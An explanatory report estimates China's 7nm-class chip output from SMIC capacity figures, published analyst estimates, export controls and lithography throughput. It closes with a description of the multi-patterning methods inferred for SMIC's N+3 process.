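# Estimating China's 7nm-class chip output: wafer capacity, yields and cost

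## What the estimates count, and who makes 7nm-class chips in China

China's 7nm-class chip output is the quantity of logic chips that Chinese factories make with processes roughly equal to the one TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, brought into volume production in 2018. It includes the processors in Huawei's flagship phones and the Ascend series, Huawei's chips for training and running AI models. Most of it comes from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which publishes its total capacity but not its 7nm-class capacity. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the output from anonymous sources in the press, lithography machine sales, teardowns of finished products and assumptions about yield.

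Governments want to know how many AI chips China can make because chip supply limits a country's computing power for AI, and the United States has built much of its AI policy around restricting China's supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, wanted to know how capable Chinese AI systems would become and whether large-scale chip smuggling was likely, so they wrote public forecasting questions on Chinese chipmaking. For scale, they estimated that GPT-4, then the leading language model, used about 25,000 AI chips.

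### Wafers, dies and process names

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a round slice of silicon that measures 300 mm across for advanced logic. It then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies on a base, wires them up and, for most AI chips, places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both the bare die and the packaged device. Estimates must distinguish the two because each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so a million 910C dies make at most half a million 910Cs.

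A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names once referred to a physical length on the chip but no longer do; Grunewald and Phenicie compare them to "4G" and "5G" in mobile networks. "7nm-class" roughly indicates how densely a process packs its transistors. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone chip for *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* and found that SMIC's newest process reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7nm process. Press reports sometimes call the same SMIC process "5nm", so figures for Chinese 5nm and 7nm wafers may count some of the same wafers.

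Lithography sets how fine a chip's features can be. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer, use 193 nm light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines and rely on multi-patterning, which means printing one fine layer through several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching. TSMC also made its first 7nm generation without EUV. However, each extra exposure adds chances for defects, as the German technology site heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains.

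Catastrophic yield is the share of dies with no defects that stop them from working. Parametric yield is the share of working dies that meet the limits for speed, power and leakage. Reports of a SMIC process's yield often don't specify which of the two they give.

### The estimation chain

Nearly every estimate of Chinese AI chip output that starts from wafers is some version of this product:

**good chips = wafers started × share given to the product × dies per wafer × catastrophic yield × parametric yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip**

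Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers in a month and uses 40% of them for an AI chip with two logic dies. If 150 dies fit on a wafer, those 4,000 wafers carry 600,000 dies. A catastrophic yield of 50% leaves 300,000 that work, and a parametric yield of 80% leaves 240,000 that Huawei could use. At two dies each, those make 120,000 packages, and a packaging yield of 90% leaves 108,000 that work. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real factory.

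Errors compound because the terms are multiplied together. If the wafers, the share and the three yields are each set 10% too high, the total is 61% too high. In practice, nobody outside the companies knows any of these five numbers to within 10%.

The chain also covers only logic dies. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI regards as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production in 2026. When memory runs short, working logic dies sit in storage, so the chain gives only an upper limit on finished chips. Epoch AI instead reached its figure of 1.5 million by adding up the memory that Huawei could get from each supplier.

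### Capacity, starts and finished output

Newspapers use "output" to mean several different things. Installed capacity is the number of wafers a month that a fab's existing machines could process. Planned capacity is the capacity the fab's owners hope to install by some date. Wafer starts are the wafers that enter the production line. Finished output is what leaves the line, counted in wafers, dies or packaged chips.

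In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China wanted to raise production at the 7nm and possibly 5nm level from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of Nikkei's sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. By industry convention, these figures are wafers per month. Only the figure below 20,000 describes actual production at the time, and the largest target is more than 25 times as big.

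Installed machines do not reach full output immediately. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) describes how a customer's product moves from a small trial batch to "risk production", when engineers raise the yield and expand capacity, and then to mass production. A wafer also spends months in the factory. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and having a finished Ascend. If logic wafers follow a similar schedule, those started in September count towards the next year's chips.

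The usual way to estimate output from capacity is to multiply by utilisation, the wafers a fab processes as a share of its capacity. SMIC's utilisation was 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That is a company-wide average, and most of SMIC's wafers are for much older kinds of chip, so utilisation on the 7nm lines could be well above or below it.

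SMIC's capacity figures are also easy to misread because the company counts in 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents. It converts each 300 mm (12-inch) wafer into 2.25 of them, the ratio of the two areas, (300 ÷ 200)². Figures from the trade site AnySilicon match this conversion within rounding. SMIC's management said it had added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in the second quarter of 2026, which equals 18,000 in 200 mm equivalents, and total capacity rose by 19,000 that quarter, from 1.078 million to 1.097 million.

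By the third quarter the total was 1,116,800 a month, equal to about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. Nikkei's 20,000 advanced wafers, the upper bound for the whole country in February, equals 45,000 in SMIC's unit, or 4% of that total. If SMIC doubled its 7nm-class capacity, the increase would be hard to distinguish from a few quarters of ordinary growth.

### The producers

SMIC has brought three 7nm-class processes into production. Chips made on N+1 were shipping by 2022. N+2 reached volume production in 2023 and became publicly known that autumn through a chip in a new Huawei phone. N+3 is the densest of the three, and Ahmad and Wagner took apart a chip made on it. SMIC discloses none of this in its formal filings, and the finest process among the research projects in its 2026 interim report is 28nm.

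Hua Hong Group is China's second-largest chipmaker, and its contract manufacturing business, Huali Microelectronics (HLMC), is preparing to become the country's second 7nm producer. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali was preparing a 7nm line at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, which until then had made 22nm and 28nm chips, and planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year (*China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, Dawn, 2026). Three Reuters sources said Huawei was collaborating on the process. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, was already using the line for a test design.

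Reuters could not establish how Huali had acquired the technology. Three months later, Ahmad and Wagner said that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali on the government's orders. If they are right, the number of wafers made on SMIC's processes will soon differ from the number made in SMIC's fabs.

The factories linked to Huawei are the hardest producers to classify. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of that year and that two more would follow in 2026. Together, the three plants might exceed SMIC's capacity on similar lines at the time, which SMIC planned to double in 2026. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* reports that the ownership of the plants was unclear and that Huawei told the Financial Times it had no plans for fabs of its own. In March 2026, Reuters still described SMIC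 as the only domestic company able to make 7nm chips. Either the first plant was late, or it was running and SMIC was operating it. An estimate that adds "Huawei fabs" to SMIC's total assumes that the plant was running, and if SMIC was operating it, the estimate may count the same wafers twice.

### The products

Two Huawei product lines take up much of this capacity. Kirin chips go into phones, and Ascend chips go into data centres. SMIC makes the Kirin 9000S, 9010 and 9020 on N+2 and the later Kirin 9030 on N+3. The Ascend 910B has one large logic die, the 910C has two, and the Ascend 950, the main model of 2026, has two smaller ones that SMIC makes on N+3. The 950PR and 950DT versions of the 950 have different memory but the same logic die, so they count as one product when counting wafers.

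A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the area of one die gives an upper limit on the number of chips per wafer, since it assumes that no dies are defective or lost at the round edge.

| Chip | Use | Logic die, sq mm (approx.) | Logic dies per chip | Upper limit of chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | Phones | 140 | 1 | 504 |
| Ascend 910B | AI | 665 | 1 | 106 |
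| Ascend 910C | AI | 665 | 2 | 53 |
| Ascend 950 | AI | 400 | 2 | 88 |

How wafers are divided among products therefore matters as much as how many there are. If Huawei moves one wafer from phone chips to AI chips, it gets up to 504 fewer Kirins and at most 88 more Ascend 950s. Other designers, including Biren, also want wafers.

Ascend shipments are also a poor guide to Chinese production up to 2025, because many of the logic dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. After that, Ascend shipments should track Chinese wafer and memory output much more closely.

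### Export controls

Each set of export controls affects a different term in the chain. The oldest, the ban on EUV, forces SMIC to use multi-patterning, which affects yield and cost. EUV machines have never been exportable to China; under US pressure, the Netherlands blocked their sale from 2019 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that some EUV technology had reached China anyway, but US officials declined to show Bloomberg their evidence. ASML told Reuters, in a statement carried by Euronext, that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. Unless evidence appears, an estimate should assume that China makes its chips with DUV machines.

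Losing access to TSMC in late 2020 made Huawei dependent on SMIC. The United States imposed much broader controls on 7 October 2022, banning the export to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, restricting Chinese AI chip designers' use of foreign fabs, and limiting sales of US chipmaking equipment and design software. It tightened the rules in October 2023. Japan announced its own controls on key equipment and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands followed in June.

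The Dutch rules, which took effect that September, affect wafer capacity because they cover the immersion DUV machines that SMIC's 7nm-class processes depend on. They came in stages, by model. Around the end of 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two of the newer machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The older NXT:1970i and 1980i came under Dutch licensing only on 7 September 2024, and that change mostly moved licensing from the US government to the Dutch government, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). China had years to buy immersion machines, and the controls did not remove the ones it already had. In December 2024 new controls on HBM made memory a limit on the output of finished chips.

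The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would extend export controls to more DUV models and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the US applied its own to their companies' equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went much too far and could end ASML's business in China, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The servicing clause matters most for wafer estimates. Earlier rules mainly slowed the growth of China's stock of machines, but a fab that cannot get repairs or spare parts may lose capacity it already has.

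## Reading the published wafer figures

Published figures for China's 7nm-class production in 2025 range from fewer than 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and forecasts for 2026 range from 42,000 to 60,000. Much of the spread comes from people counting different things under similar names. Some of it reflects real disagreement about how much equipment is running, which SMIC's accounts help to narrow even though they never mention 7nm.

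### The main estimates

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives one of the higher figures. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers per month (wpm) by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative and thought Huawei's own fabs could add to it. A month later, Morgan Stanley forecast 22,000 wpm in 2025, about half of SemiAnalysis's figure, and 42,000 in 2026, according to Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025).

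In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put SMIC's 7nm production at 20,000 wafers a month. Its sources said the company was aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year, which is close to the SemiAnalysis figure. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said that SMIC already had enough immersion DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month at two Shanghai factories, SN1 and SN2. SMIC was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Two other Chinese chip firms, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had stockpiled such tools, and SMIC obtained them in a deal that closed in the first quarter of 2025. CSIS concluded that floor space would be the next limit.

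Nikkei Asia's starting point of under 20,000, from February 2026, is much lower. The article, *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, attributes that figure and the target of 100,000 to two people, only one of whom mentioned the further 500,000 by 2030.

Morgan Stanley also estimated that SMIC would use 7,000 wpm for AI chips alone in 2025 and at best 18,000 by 2027, according to Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Zafar worked from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media, and the article's revenue figure is wrong. It puts SMIC's 2025 revenue from these chips at RMB 58.5 million, at RMB 50,000 per chip, which implies 1,170 chips, or about 50 wafers at the yield in the same article. The bank presumably meant billions. The wafer figures look reasonable, since 7,000 is about a third of the bank's total of 22,000.

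UBS's figures are the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a UBS note that puts the "capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs at 30,000 to 50,000 wpm in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. The note also mentions a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wpm by the end of 2027. "Expansion" more naturally means capacity added during the year. If so, the two ranges add 80,000 to 110,000 wpm to whatever existed before, and the target requires no sudden jump. The article instead treats the first range as China's existing capacity at 28nm and below, which would leave China with 50,000 to 60,000 wpm at the end of 2026 and about 100,000 to add in 2027.

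The table compares these figures with SMIC's total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about 496,000 wafers (300 mm) a month. Where a figure covers the whole country, its share of SMIC's capacity only indicates its scale.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Wafers per month | Basis | Share of 496,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC's 7nm production | 20,000 | Think tank's figure, no source given | 4% |
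| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC's 7nm target for end-2025 | 50,000 | Unnamed sources | 10% |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 (end-2025), 60,000 (2026), 80,000 (2027) | Research firm's model | 9%, 12%, 16% |
| Morgan Stanley, via Investing.com | October 2025 | Capacity at 7nm and below | 22,000 (2025), 42,000 (2026) | Bank forecast | 4%, 8% |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips only | 7,000 (2025), 18,000 at best (2027) | Bank forecast, second-hand | 1%, 4% |
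| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | National output of advanced chips | Under 20,000 | Two unnamed people | Under 4% |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | National target, one to two years ahead | 100,000 | Two unnamed people | 20% |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | Further national capacity by 2030 | 500,000 | One unnamed person | 101% |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | "Capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs | 30,000–50,000 (2025), 50,000–60,000 or more (2026) | Industry discussions | 6–10%, 10–12% |
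| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | National target for end-2027 | 150,000–160,000 | Industry discussions | 30–32% |
| Reuters, via Dawn | March 2026 | Huali's planned 7nm capacity, end-2026 | A few thousand | Two unnamed people | About 1% |

Later publications mostly describe the shortage rather than measure it. In *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), the chip analysis firm TechInsights considered a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity. Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Bernstein analyst Mark Li told Nikkei Asia that China's leading chipmakers were expanding into more advanced processes, but the article quotes no wafer figure from Bernstein.

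### Why figures for the same date differ

Published figures for the turn of 2025 to 2026 include 50,000, 45,000, 22,000 and "less than 20,000" wafers per month (wpm). The lag between capacity and output explains only part of this gap, although the usual explanation is that the high figures are capacity and the low ones are output. Suppose SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wpm during 2025 and a wafer took three months to finish. Wafers finished in January 2026 would have been started in October, when capacity was already around 40,000 wpm. The lag would then explain a difference of about 5,000 wpm, or more if most of the new machines arrived at the very end of the year. Morgan Stanley's 22,000 is also a capacity figure, so the lag can't explain why it is about half of SemiAnalysis's.

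Published figures also cover different ranges of processes. CSIS's 85,000 refers to wafers with FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, which SMIC uses for its 14nm process as well as its 7nm-class ones. CSIS assigned about half of these, 42,500, to SN2, the factory for 7nm and 5nm. SMIC's target of 50,000 was higher, and CSIS could not tell whether SMIC meant to move some 7nm work into SN1 or had found a way to fit more into SN2. Nikkei Asia says the industry generally counts 10nm and below as advanced, while UBS's "advanced" fabs may include 28nm lines. A figure that includes 28nm is of very little use for estimating 7nm output, because 28nm wafers need far less multi-patterning and many more Chinese factories can make them.

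The published figures also differ in which factories they count. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that SN2 was the only plant in China with a working 7nm line. A year later Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC was copying its process to its Beijing plants. SemiAnalysis also includes Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware. Nikkei's figures, including the 100,000, cover the whole country, so they already count Hua Hong and several companies linked to Huawei. One of these, PengXinWei, runs development and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, hopes to make chips more advanced than 10nm.

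Headlines can easily confuse production targets with installed machines. SMIC's 50,000 was a goal for December 2025. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000, no higher than CSIS's figure for SMIC alone a year earlier, before the new tools had started production. Either the expansion had added almost no output or one of the figures was out of date when it was published.

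Missing tools are a plausible reason for a shortfall. A production line needs every type of machine, and the scarcest one limits its output. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the machines to go with it, so the equipment might not form production lines that year. Zhao didn't say which processes the equipment was for; Tom's Hardware presumed it was for the advanced ones. Morgan Stanley had been more optimistic a few months earlier, when it thought the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC had already replaced the imported equipment that used to hold back advanced production. If missing machines did hold back the 7nm lines, estimates based on purchases of lithography machines will be too high.

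Nikkei's figures reappeared within days in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), on TrendForce and in Tom's Hardware. All of these reports go back to the same two people, so the repetition makes weak evidence look strong. Some reports also changed the details. Tom's Hardware changed Nikkei's "wafers" to wafer starts, and Вакуленчик, in *China to Boost 7nm Chip Production 25-Fold by 2030*, changed the 20,000 wafers to 20,000 chips. Since one wafer holds up to 504 of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chips, that mistake can make output look hundreds of times too small. The "25-fold" in the title comes from dividing 500,000 by 20,000, but Nikkei's source spoke of an additional 500,000. Added to the first 100,000, that would make a thirtyfold increase.

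The two figures around 50,000 may not be independent either. CSIS relied on industry sources, and SemiAnalysis published a model but not all of the inputs. Analysts who follow SMIC talk to many of the same suppliers, and if several suppliers repeat a company's target, analysts can end up reporting it as an estimate.

### What SMIC's accounts can rule out

SMIC splits its wafer revenue by region, wafer size and use, but not by process. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) lists the shares for the third quarter of 2026. Wafers of 300 mm brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue, but SMIC makes 28nm chips on them too. Consumer electronics accounted for 40.6%, industrial and automotive chips for 19.3%, computers and tablets for 18.3%, smartphones for 14.3%, and connected and wearable devices for 7.5%. There is no category for data centres, so an outsider can't tell where Ascend dies would appear.

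Strong demand for "AI chips" at SMIC is weak evidence of 7nm growth. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that when quarterly revenue beat expectations, Zhao credited AI-related chips, naming BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers. BCD is a process for power-management chips, which don't need 7nm transistors. In May, AASTOCKS reported, Morgan Stanley had attributed SMIC's strong guidance partly to "robust expansion in advanced-node capacity", and also to a better product mix and higher BCD prices. The bank may be right, but company-wide guidance would look much the same if most of the growth came from power chips.

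The total is more useful for checking how fast 7nm capacity could have grown. SMIC had capacity for 1.02 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, and 1.117 million a year later. The increase of about 97,000 equals 43,000 wafers of 300 mm. This is close to Zhao's early 2026 forecast that capacity across all processes would grow by about 40,000 by the end of the year.

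SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 requires 15,000 more 7nm-class wafers a month, or 35% of one year's growth at SMIC. Morgan Stanley's requires 20,000 more, or 47%. Both are possible, although either would be a large share of the growth for chips that made up a tenth or less of the total. Going from 20,000 to Nikkei's 100,000 in one year would take almost twice SMIC's growth for a year. Doing it in two years would take nearly all of two years' growth, leaving almost nothing for the power and memory chips that Zhao says customers are demanding. Other companies would have to supply much of the increase.

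The true figure could exceed this ceiling because SMIC can convert a 14nm line to 7nm without adding to its total. It might also run lines for Huawei that it leaves out of its own capacity figures.

Utilisation gives a second check, this time on the idea that SMIC has a large block of idle 7nm capacity. If SMIC had 45,000 wpm installed and the country produced fewer than 20,000, more than 25,000 were idle. In the first quarter of 2026 SMIC's utilisation was 93.1%, according to AnySilicon, on a capacity equal to about 479,000 wafers of 300 mm. The idle part of the whole company was then about 33,000 wafers a month. Three-quarters of it would have had to be in the 7nm lines, even though companies were competing for them. By the third quarter utilisation was 97.3%, and idle capacity across the company had shrunk to:

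496,000 × (1 − 0.973) ≈ 13,400 wafers per month

If the reported total includes the 7nm lines, most of them must now be running. So some of the gap between the SemiAnalysis and Nikkei figures is probably machines that SMIC had bought but not yet turned into working lines, which it would have no reason to report as capacity. Nikkei's sources may also have given too low a figure.

Utilisation is a loose measure, so the calculation is only a rough guide. TrendForce reported in 2026 that Hua Hong's utilisation exceeded 100%, which is possible because a fab's rated capacity assumes a particular mix of products. If SMIC's older lines also ran above their rated capacity, its other lines could have more idle capacity than the overall figure suggests. Utilisation also doesn't convert exactly into shipments. Multiplying SMIC's monthly capacity at the end of the second quarter of 2026 by three months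 and by its 93.7% utilisation gives 3.08 million wafers in 200 mm equivalents, but it shipped 2.87 million, 7% fewer. Capacity grew during the quarter, and wafers leave the factory months after they enter it.

Hua Hong's accounts may be even less useful for estimating Huali's 7nm capacity. TrendForce says the listed company's purchase from Huali covers Fab 5, which makes chips at 40nm and above. The 7nm line is at Fab 6. If that factory stays outside the listed company, its capacity will not appear in the quarterly figures.

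### Grading a new figure

A reader who meets a new number can work through the following steps.

1. Find the first publication and count the people behind it. Five articles that cite Nikkei add up to one report with two sources.
2. Check the unit. The number should be wafers of 300 mm per month. Divide by 2.25 if it is in SMIC's 200 mm equivalents, and discard the article if it has confused wafers with chips.
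3. Decide whether the number is finished output, wafer starts, installed capacity, machines bought or a target, and for what date. A forecast "for 2026" may mean the average for the year or the level in December, and in a period of fast growth the two can differ by a third.
4. Write down which processes and whose factories it covers. "Advanced" needs a definition, and a national figure already contains SMIC.
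5. Divide it by SMIC's total capacity, then divide the implied yearly increase by 43,000. An increase above about half of SMIC's growth needs an explanation, such as converted lines or another company's factory.
6. Look at what the source used the number to argue. Patel and colleagues wanted to show that memory, and not logic, limits Huawei's production, and a high wafer capacity supports that argument. This is no proof that their figure is wrong, but it is a reason to want a second one.

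Installed capacity figures deserve the most weight when the source states their scope, even if the model behind them is private. Output figures from anonymous sources come second because outsiders can rarely check them. Targets should serve as an upper limit at most, because a company may miss them. For example, nothing published since confirms that SMIC reached its goal for 2025.

Nikkei's target for 2030 fails at the fifth step. Adding 500,000 wafers a month would match SMIC's current capacity for all chips. The trade association SEMI put world capacity at 7nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI: Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028*. China would have to add nearly as much capacity as SEMI expected the world to add over those four years, without EUV machines. The target may reflect a real ambition,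 but it should not be used in a forecast.

### A range for late 2026

A defensible range for China's installed 7nm-class capacity in late 2026 is 30,000 to 65,000 wpm, with 45,000 as the central value.

The low end is the upper limit of Nikkei's figure, 20,000, plus a quarter of the 43,000 wafers by which SMIC's total grew in a year. A quarter is less than either SemiAnalysis or Morgan Stanley assumed, and it allows for SMIC's growth in power and memory chips. A lower estimate would mean China added very little 7nm capacity in a year when the government was pressing for it and SMIC's customers were competing for wafers. The high end is SemiAnalysis's 60,000 plus a few thousand for Huali. The central value is Morgan Stanley's 42,000 plus a similar addition, and it is a compromise between sources that disagree rather than a measurement.

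Huali hardly affects the result. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry in August 2026, and heise expected Huali's line to support mainly small-scale production at the end of the year. The range leaves out separate Huawei plants because there is no firm evidence that any of them makes 7nm-class chips in volume. If one does, and SMIC's figures exclude it, even 65,000 could be too low.

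Wafer starts will be somewhat below capacity. SMIC's average utilisation of 97.3% is probably too high for lines that are still adding machines, so 90% is a reasonable assumption. That gives 27,000 to 58,000 starts a month, with about 40,000 in the middle.

These are monthly rates for the end of the year, so multiplying them by twelve would overstate 2026 production. If starts rose steadily from 20,000 in January to 40,000 in December, the year's total would be 360,000 wafers, not 480,000.

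## Checking wafer capacity against lithography machines

The range of 30,000 to 65,000 wafers a month for late 2026 rests on press reports, bank forecasts and SMIC's accounts. Lithography machines offer a more independent check. Immersion DUV machines, or scanners, print the finest layers of every 7nm-class wafer made in China. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts ASML's share of the world market for these machines at 98.7%, and ASML publishes China's share of its sales. A source is wrong if it credits a factory with more wafers than the factory's machines could print.

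### The formula

A scanner prints one pattern across a whole wafer. The wafer then leaves for etching and other steps before it comes back for the next pattern. Each visit is a pass, and a factory's lithography capacity is

**wafers per month = machines × passes per hour × hours per month × availability ÷ passes per wafer**

Availability is the share of the month that a machine spends on wafers for sale. Maintenance, test wafers, repeated exposures and waiting time reduce it.

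Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, made this calculation for SMIC's first 7nm factory. They had heard that it would have 15 immersion machines by the middle of 2024. ASML rates its NXT:1980Fi at 330 passes an hour, and they halved that to 165 for two reasons. SMIC mostly had an older version, the 1980Di, and it probably used a higher dose, meaning more light per exposure, which takes longer. They counted 60 passes per wafer. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so:

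15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 29,700 wafers per month

Patel and colleagues rounded this to 30,000 and described it as actual production, but the calculation doesn't account for downtime. At 80% availability, which is an assumption rather than a SMIC figure, the result is about 23,800.

The figure of 60 passes could be too low or too high. The process has "over 60" lithography layers, so 60 is a minimum, and a layer that needs two exposures counts as two passes. However, only about 40 of the layers are critical. Older immersion machines, including Nikon's, and simpler scanners that don't use water can print some of the others, which frees the best machines for more wafers.

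Rumours in China put the same factory at 50,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues thought this possible if SMIC needed only 50 passes per wafer on these machines and used doses closer to those ASML used for its rating. With no downtime, each machine would need about 231 passes an hour, or 70% of the rating. With 80% availability it would need 289, or 88%, which leaves little room for a higher dose. If the wafers still needed 60 passes, each machine would need 347 an hour at 80% availability, which is above ASML's rating.

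| Case | Machines | Passes per hour | Availability | Passes per wafer | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 calculation | 15 | 165 | 100% | 60 | 29,700 |
| With downtime | 15 | 165 | 80% | 60 | 23,800 |
| Ten fewer passes | 15 | 165 | 80% | 50 | 28,500 |
| Critical passes only | 15 | 165 | 80% | 40 | 35,600 |
| Fewer passes, lower dose, no downtime | 15 | 231 | 100% | 50 | 49,900 |
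| Fewer passes, much lower dose | 15 | 289 | 80% | 50 | 49,900 |
| Critical passes only, lower dose | 15 | 231 | 80% | 40 | 49,900 |
| More machines | 32 | 165 | 80% | 60 | 50,700 |

The easiest way to reach 50,000 is with 32 machines. SMIC reportedly had "well over 30" advanced immersion scanners in 2023, but it also needed those scanners for other processes.

The case with downtime gives about 1,600 wafers a month per machine, which can be used to check other claims. Its total is also close to the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported for SMIC in early 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because CSIS's sources said that SMIC had plenty of scanners and was short of other tools.

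### How multi-patterning works

Passes per wafer are the hardest term to estimate because they depend on how the factory prints lines that are too fine for its machines. The limit for a single exposure is

**half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines. With 193 nm light, this gives a theoretical minimum half-pitch of about 36 nm. Tom's Hardware gives 38 nm for ASML's NXT:1950i, an immersion scanner from 2008, which corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.27. In practice, one exposure can therefore print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm. Newer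 immersion machines are faster and align their patterns better, but they have the same limit because they use the same wavelength and aperture.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) halves the pitch by using both sides of each printed line:

1. The factory prints lines at twice the final pitch and etches them into a sacrificial material. These lines are called mandrels.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the mandrels and the gaps between them.
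3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a strip, or spacer, against each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers remain for every line it printed.
5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.
6. It sends the wafer back to the scanner to print cuts, which divide the long parallel lines into wires of the right length.
7. It measures the width of the lines and the position of the cuts, and inspects the wafer for defects.

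The method is "self-aligned" because the mandrels fix the position of the spacers, so the scanner does not have to place a second set of lines between the lines of the first.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4, with the first spacers serving as the new mandrels. Lines printed 128 nm apart end up 32 nm apart. This adds at least one deposition and two etches, but no exposure. SAQP uses more scanner time mainly because of the cuts, which often lie too close together on the finer grid to fit on one mask. The factory then has to spread them over several masks and expose each one separately. The same is true of the small holes that connect one layer of wiring to the next.

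Small errors also build up. If the film is slightly too thick, the lines move closer together on one side and further apart on the other, and a second round of spacers adds to the error. Ahmad and Wagner saw signs of this in SMIC's N+3 process, where the lowest metal lines varied in width from 21.5 to 24 nm.

### What N+3's pitches do to wafer output

In a June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner measured the main pitches in N+3 and inferred the patterning methods from cross-sections of the chip. These methods are therefore the most likely explanations, not SMIC's own description. In the table, the methods for the gates and the fourth metal layer, M3, are inferred from the 76 nm limit.

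| Feature | Pitch in N+3 | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30–32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Transistor gates | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| Lowest metal layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| M1 | 38 nm | Double patterning |
| M2 | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| M3 | 44 nm | Double patterning |
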